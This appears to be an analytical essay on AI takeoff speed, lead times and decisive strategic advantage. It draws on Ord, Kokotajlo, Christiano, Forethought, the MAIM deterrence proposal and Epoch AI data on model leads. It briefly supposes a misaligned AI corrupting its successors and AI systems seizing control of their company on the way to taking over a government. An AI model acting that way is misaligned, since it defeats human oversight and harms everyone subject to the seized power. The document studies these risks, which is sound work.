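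Ord expects growth to happen roughly in phases. At first, human research produces steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, improvement rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth may continue at a fast but steady rate, and eventually it slows as capability approaches a limit. Someone could reach a decisive strategic advantage in any of these phases, including the first.

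Self-improvement may reach its limit well below perfect intelligence. Ord's possible causes include too little training data, the physical limits of silicon chips, and the limits of neural networks. Self-improvement probably must stop eventually, but this would prevent domination only if it stopped below the threshold. Anyone who expects a dangerous explosion therefore has to show that the limit is high enough, and a few successful rounds are not sufficient evidence of that.

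Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. But he doesn't conclude that slower growth would be safe, as his example of a constant tenfold speed-up shows.

Even when two systems reach the same capability, the number of rounds may affect how well people understand them and whose goals they serve. Ord argues that larger jumps between models would leave society with less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. In the earlier example, people could examine the steady system at seven stages before it crossed the threshold, but the one-step system would have no intermediate version to study. More rounds also carry a risk, since one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

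### How the scale changes the shape of growth

"Twice present capability" has no clear meaning until we choose a scale. Measured in tasks per week, the steady system doubles from 100 to 200 in eight rounds. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 100 tasks becomes 2 and 10,000 tasks becomes 4, so doubling means reaching 10,000 tasks per week, which would take 49 rounds. The system's growth is exponential in tasks per week and linear on the logarithmic scale.

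Changing the scale doesn't change when a system crosses a threshold, as long as we convert the threshold too. On the logarithmic scale, 200 tasks becomes about 2.3, and the steady system still passes it in the eighth round. This makes it useful to define a threshold by something a system can do, because people can agree on whether the system can do it even if they disagree about whether progress is exponential.

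In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that giving a machine n times as much processing capacity would make it more than n times as productive at science, because its parts could share information much better than separate people can. If so, a machine might double its scientific output well before its hardware doubled. Someone tracking only the hardware could therefore underestimate how close the machine was to a given level of scientific output.

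A logarithm can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, but it can't remove a singularity. If a number grows without limit, its logarithm does too. Other changes of scale can remove one, and Ord gives the example of reliability. Suppose we measure the share of hours in which a system makes no mistakes, and also the average time between mistakes:

| Hours without a mistake | Average time between mistakes |
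|---|---|
| 99% | 100 hours |
| 99.5% | 200 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

An improvement from 99% to 99.5% doubles the second measure but barely changes the first. When the system stops making mistakes, the second measure becomes infinite, while the first reaches 100%. This infinity doesn't require anything physically impossible. Ord compares it to the infinity that early equations produced at a black hole's event horizon, which came only from the choice of coordinates.

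He warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, is somewhat like the average time between mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems. An infinite time horizon would therefore not establish a decisive strategic advantage. METR's current tasks take people at most about 16 hours, but adding endlessly long tasks would not remove this limitation.

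### Why local measurements can't settle whether growth will explode

We can't tell from measurements over a few rounds whether a singularity will follow, because both of Ord's conditions depend on what happens in all later rounds. Suppose two systems each gain 10% per round for ten rounds, after which one keeps gaining 10% and the other's gains halve each round. The first will grow without limit and the second will soon level off, but their records through the tenth round are identical.

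Measurement error makes the problem worse. In Ord's examples, rounds that take 1/n years never lead to a singularity, while rounds that take 1/n¹·⁰¹ years can. If the first round takes a year in both cases, the tenth takes 36.5 days in one and 35.7 in the other. No company could infer the long-term pattern from a difference of less than a day, especially when training runs vary in length for ordinary reasons.

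Recent measurements of r still provide some evidence. Ord also recommends checking whether returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. These measurements should change a forecast, but a result close to the boundary can't settle it.

Reaching a finite threshold is easier to forecast because it doesn't depend on what happens after infinitely many rounds. If the steady system is at 161 after five rounds and each round takes two months, three more rounds at the same rate will take it past 200 in six months. This forecast could fail if the next round produces an unusually large gain. The one-step system had no earlier results from which to forecast its gain.

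Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. To estimate when a system might cross a threshold, governments would also need to know its present capability and the gain from each round, both measured on the same scale as the threshold.

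## Rivals, lead time and a threshold that moves

The threshold of 200 tasks a week in the earlier example is fixed, but in practice it would rise as rivals improve, because a decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over others. Other companies and governments will also get better AI, patch their software and strengthen their armed forces, so a system that could have overpowered them in January may be too weak by June. This is a serious objection to the view that the level reached is what matters.

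If each round lasts a month and the threshold rises by 5% a month from 200, the slowing system from the earlier example still never reaches it. The steady system, which gains 10% a month, crosses in the fifteenth month instead of the eighth, and would never cross if the threshold also rose by 10% a month. The one-step system reaches 250 in its first month, when the threshold is 210, but falls below the threshold by the fifth month, when the threshold is 255.

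Speed matters because a system has to improve faster than its opponents. An actor that crosses the threshold can still lose its advantage a few months later.

Some defences improve much more slowly than AI does. A company can patch a software flaw in days, but stockpiling vaccines or protecting a power grid takes years. A country with better AI isn't safer from an epidemic until it uses that AI to prepare for one. A fixed threshold is a reasonable approximation for attacks on targets whose defences improve this slowly.

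### How speed turns lead time into a capability gap

*Lead time* is how long a rival needs to reach the level the leader has now. If the lead is L months and both sides double their capability every D months, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the rival's.

| Lead time | Doubling time for both | Doublings ahead | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.5 | 1.41 times |
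| 6 months | 1 month | 6 | 64 times |
| 2 months | 1 month | 2 | 4 times |

The last row shows what happens if the rival steals or successfully imitates the leader's system from two months ago. The number of improvement rounds doesn't appear in the formula.

The calculation assumes that both sides follow the same path, that the doubling time is constant, and that the lead stays the same length in months. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because whatever speeds up the leader may speed up its rivals at the same time.

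A 64-fold gap in capability also doesn't necessarily make one side 64 times as powerful. A company that completes 64 times as many research tasks as its rival may still have to wait for the same factories. But if two sides are racing to find the same software flaw, being twice as fast could be enough to win.

Christiano estimates that a team with $1 billion would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, or just over 13 doublings. If productivity doubled every month, the team would need a lead of more than 13 months over everyone else. By the same reasoning, a company with a budget of $100 billion would need a 100-fold gain, and so a lead of between six and seven months.

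### Takeoff speed and the frontrunner

Whether a takeoff produces a single winner depends partly on how long it lasts compared with the leader's head start. A rival six months behind will still be near human level when the leader finishes a takeoff of a few days, but it will go through nearly all of a thirty-year takeoff alongside the leader.

Bostrom thinks a fast or medium takeoff is likely but does not exclude a slow one, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*. Beyond a *crossover* point, the AI does much of the work of improving itself, so the total effort grows as the AI gets better. He also expects each further improvement to become easier. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt that the argument works. His expectation of easier improvements also conflicts with the evidence that ideas get harder to find as algorithms advance, though growing effort could still outweigh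 that difficulty.

According to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks the frontrunner could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff, because growth after the crossover would probably be exponential. Reaching strong superintelligence months before anyone else might give the frontrunner enough time to deal with any potential rival. But if two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The leader's relative lead widens only while it grows faster than its rivals, for example because it has passed the crossover and they have not.

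Hanson expects innovations to spread before anyone pulls that far ahead. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that AI would advance through many improvements from many developers, and that those who shared and traded their work would outpace a project that tried to do everything alone. On this view, self-improvement produces a single winner only if a project advances faster by improving itself than by trading with everyone else.

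A secretive company can also benefit from other people's openness. If ten companies each make ten improvements a year, and nine publish theirs while one keeps its improvements secret, the secretive company can use 100 improvements and the others can use 90. It leads although it did only a tenth of the work. But if the nine stop sharing with it, it has 10 improvements and they have 90. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest when the other companies can exclude one that doesn't share.

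### Kokotajlo's case for a single winner in a slow takeoff

Christiano expects AI to transform the world somewhat like the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that such a *soft takeoff*, with continuous growth across many projects, would rule out a single winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the forecast but disagreed with that conclusion. He put the chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

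He starts with military history, claiming that since the Industrial Revolution the strongest country has several times been powerful enough to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He uses Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had such an advantage over the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years were, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

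The comparison is more convincing for battles than for domination. One modern ship may be able to sink an old fleet, but it can't govern the countries that built the fleet. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and wasn't decisive either, though Kokotajlo can reply that four years is much less than 30.

A project could keep a lead of that length through secrecy. Kokotajlo expected leading AI companies to "go quiet", hoarding their own discoveries while still using public ones. He argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, since people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors would not necessarily demand that a company sell its discoveries either, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept paying.

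Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo's explanation is that an entire economy leaks much more than an AI project does. He also thought a coalition of weaker projects pooling their research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would in effect be another single project, so it could gain the advantage itself.

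### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a "big mistake" by confusing a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay a year ahead.

He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks.

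In the example of two companies, everything depends on why the doubling time falls from 12 months to one:

| Cause of the faster progress | Capability gap before | Capability gap after | Lead time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company speeds up when its own AI reaches a certain level | 1.41 times | 64 times | 6 months |
| A public discovery speeds up both at the same moment | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | About 2 weeks |

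In the first case, the leader reaches the critical level six months early and doubles six times before its rival gets there, which opens a 64-fold gap. In the second case, the leader is still half a doubling ahead, but half a doubling now takes only two weeks. The 64-fold gap therefore appears only if the leader's own progress causes its acceleration.

Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose that capability doubles every month, and rivals use public discoveries immediately but need six months to reproduce private ones. If 10% of the leader's progress comes from private discoveries, the leader stays 0.6 doublings ahead, which makes it about 1.5 times as capable as its rivals and puts it 18 days ahead. If the private share is 30%, the leader is about 3.5 times as capable and just under two months ahead. It is 64 times as capable only if all its progress comes from private discoveries.

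Kokotajlo concludes in his review that when the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. This nearly reverses his original argument, though he still considers a decisive advantage possible. He thinks a corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share. It isn't obvious from a factor of 3.5 that this share would be enough, so the corporation would also need its private discoveries to speed up its later research, or some other way to widen the gap.

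Other forces could widen or narrow the lead. A leading company attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users, and may persuade governments to pass rules that hold back competitors. But a company that refuses to sell its innovations earns less and may lose to one that sells its own. One person who replied to the review suggested that the leader could keep more innovations to itself if AI research sped up while spying and leaks did not. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations, but didn't know whether it was enough to offset the shrinking lead.

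Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree less than their titles suggest. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerates, but he doesn't expect the same of a company. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government from within rather than fighting the United States. It would use lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology, probably after its own AI systems had taken control of the company. In that case, the leader has to overpower a small group of officials before it can use the strength of a large country.

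### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country with the best AI could become economically dominant without attacking others or breaking international norms.

When all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But AI that can do both mental and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought models this with the equation

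Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. Take two isolated economies with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01 a year. After 25 years, their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After 45 years they are 20 and 1.82, a ratio of 11. The smaller economy remains exactly 50 years behind throughout, like the second car on the motorway. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe part of a real country's growth.

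Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output. That may be possible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable increase would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

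The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and recreating the work of a company such as ASML would be expensive. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if output then doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon recover, and simply threatening to end trade could win it better terms.

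Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection, because followers can copy what the leader has to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with more computing at run time, and that graph made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

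Commercial interests would speed up the copying. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by teaching, for example, German workers in German factories to build better robots. The new machines would then be in Germany. An American government could forbid such sales, but this would make the whole world poorer, including its own citizens. Forethought therefore expects a leader to outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop copying. It thinks this would most likely be attempted by a bloc of allies that wants to exclude authoritarian countries, or by a small group that has seized power in a coup.

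A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts much less copying once AI systems do all the research, because no human researcher will know the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. A much larger share of progress would then stay private than it does today. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. However, if software progress stalls while robots and factories are still multiplying, rivals could have years to build equally good AI.

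A single company would have even less time. Forethought imagines one that has the only frontier AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, with nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, the company would have to double its physical capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after the arrival of human-level AI, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that a company might do better after a software intelligence explosion, but it still thinks a company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

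A temporary technological lead could become permanent dominance if the leader used it to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could stay dominant after its technological lead had disappeared. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of that energy, particularly if other countries could see what was at stake.

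### Sabotage by rivals

Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a rival that can't catch up may try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage any rival close to dominance through AI, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

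A government that expects to lose permanently to a rival has less reason to fear the consequences of attacking it. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains that once AI can do most jobs, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run. AI might also provide military dominance through drone swarms or decisive cyber weapons.

Sabotage, like theft, shortens the lead. If an attack halts the leader's work for four months, a six-month lead falls to two months. If capability doubles every month, the gap falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of 4. The attacker doesn't need to match the leader's research, and several weaker countries could cooperate on an attack without sharing their own research.

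But the attackers need to know when to act, and a software explosion inside existing data centres could be almost invisible from outside. If they wait for proof, the AI may already be able to protect the leader's computers, but acting early risks a war over a project that would have failed anyway. The leader can also spread its computing over several sites or threaten to retaliate. MAIM is therefore more likely to prevent a slow, visible attempt at dominance than a fast, secret one, and it gives an ambitious leader a reason to work in secret.

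### How long leads have lasted so far

Leads on public tests have been short since early 2024. GPT-4 held the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). The 17 models that led after GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

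The lead sometimes passed between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Seven weeks is a fair measure of how quickly a better model appears, but it understates how long one company can stay ahead.

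Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and late May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up once chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference in scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months up to October 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

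The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on the index, or nearly seven months of progress, since the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which would put the open models behind by a factor of about 3.4 in efficiency. That is a significant commercial advantage, but it is far below the 100-fold or 10,000-fold gains in Christiano's calculation.

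Private leads may be larger than public ones, because companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep them from competitors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners of Anthropic were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. If a company used a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lead of seven weeks could mean a true lead of more than four months. But if its closest rival also waited three months, the true lead would still be seven weeks. Outsiders therefore need to know both companies' release delays to work out the true lead.

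Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which Epoch AI gives as another reason to suspect a larger gap. The models' developers may have concentrated on the public tests.

Mythos also shows how a private lead can raise the threshold for everyone. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch AI sees this as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. Once a company fixes a flaw, later attackers can't use it, provided that users install the fix before someone exploits the published flaw.

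### A condition that takes rivals into account

The level reached still matters, but it has to be measured relative to opponents. A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead that is large enough, and lasts long enough, for the leader to act before others can respond.

Suppose a leader needs 16 times its rival's capability to take power, has a six-month lead, and both sides double their capability every month. The leader starts 64 times ahead. If it then stops improving its AI and uses all its computers to take power, the rival halves the gap every month, so the leader must succeed within two months, before its advantage falls below 16 times. If theft has already cut the lead to two months, the leader is only 4 times ahead and has no opportunity. A leader that could keep improving its AI while it acted would have longer, provided nobody sabotaged it.

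Estimates of how long the leader would need differ greatly. Bostrom thinks a few months with strong superintelligence might be enough. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* predicts that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", partly because robot factories could produce billions of drones. It acknowledges that scientific limits and practical obstacles could slow this down. If it takes years, a company that is a few months ahead would have to keep rivals from catching up for most of that time.

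An inspector testing the condition for a particular company would need to know its lead inside the laboratory, how quickly it and its rivals are improving, and how soon the rivals could detect and stop an attempt to take power. The size of the gap the company needs is harder to establish because it depends on what the company controls and which defences it would face.
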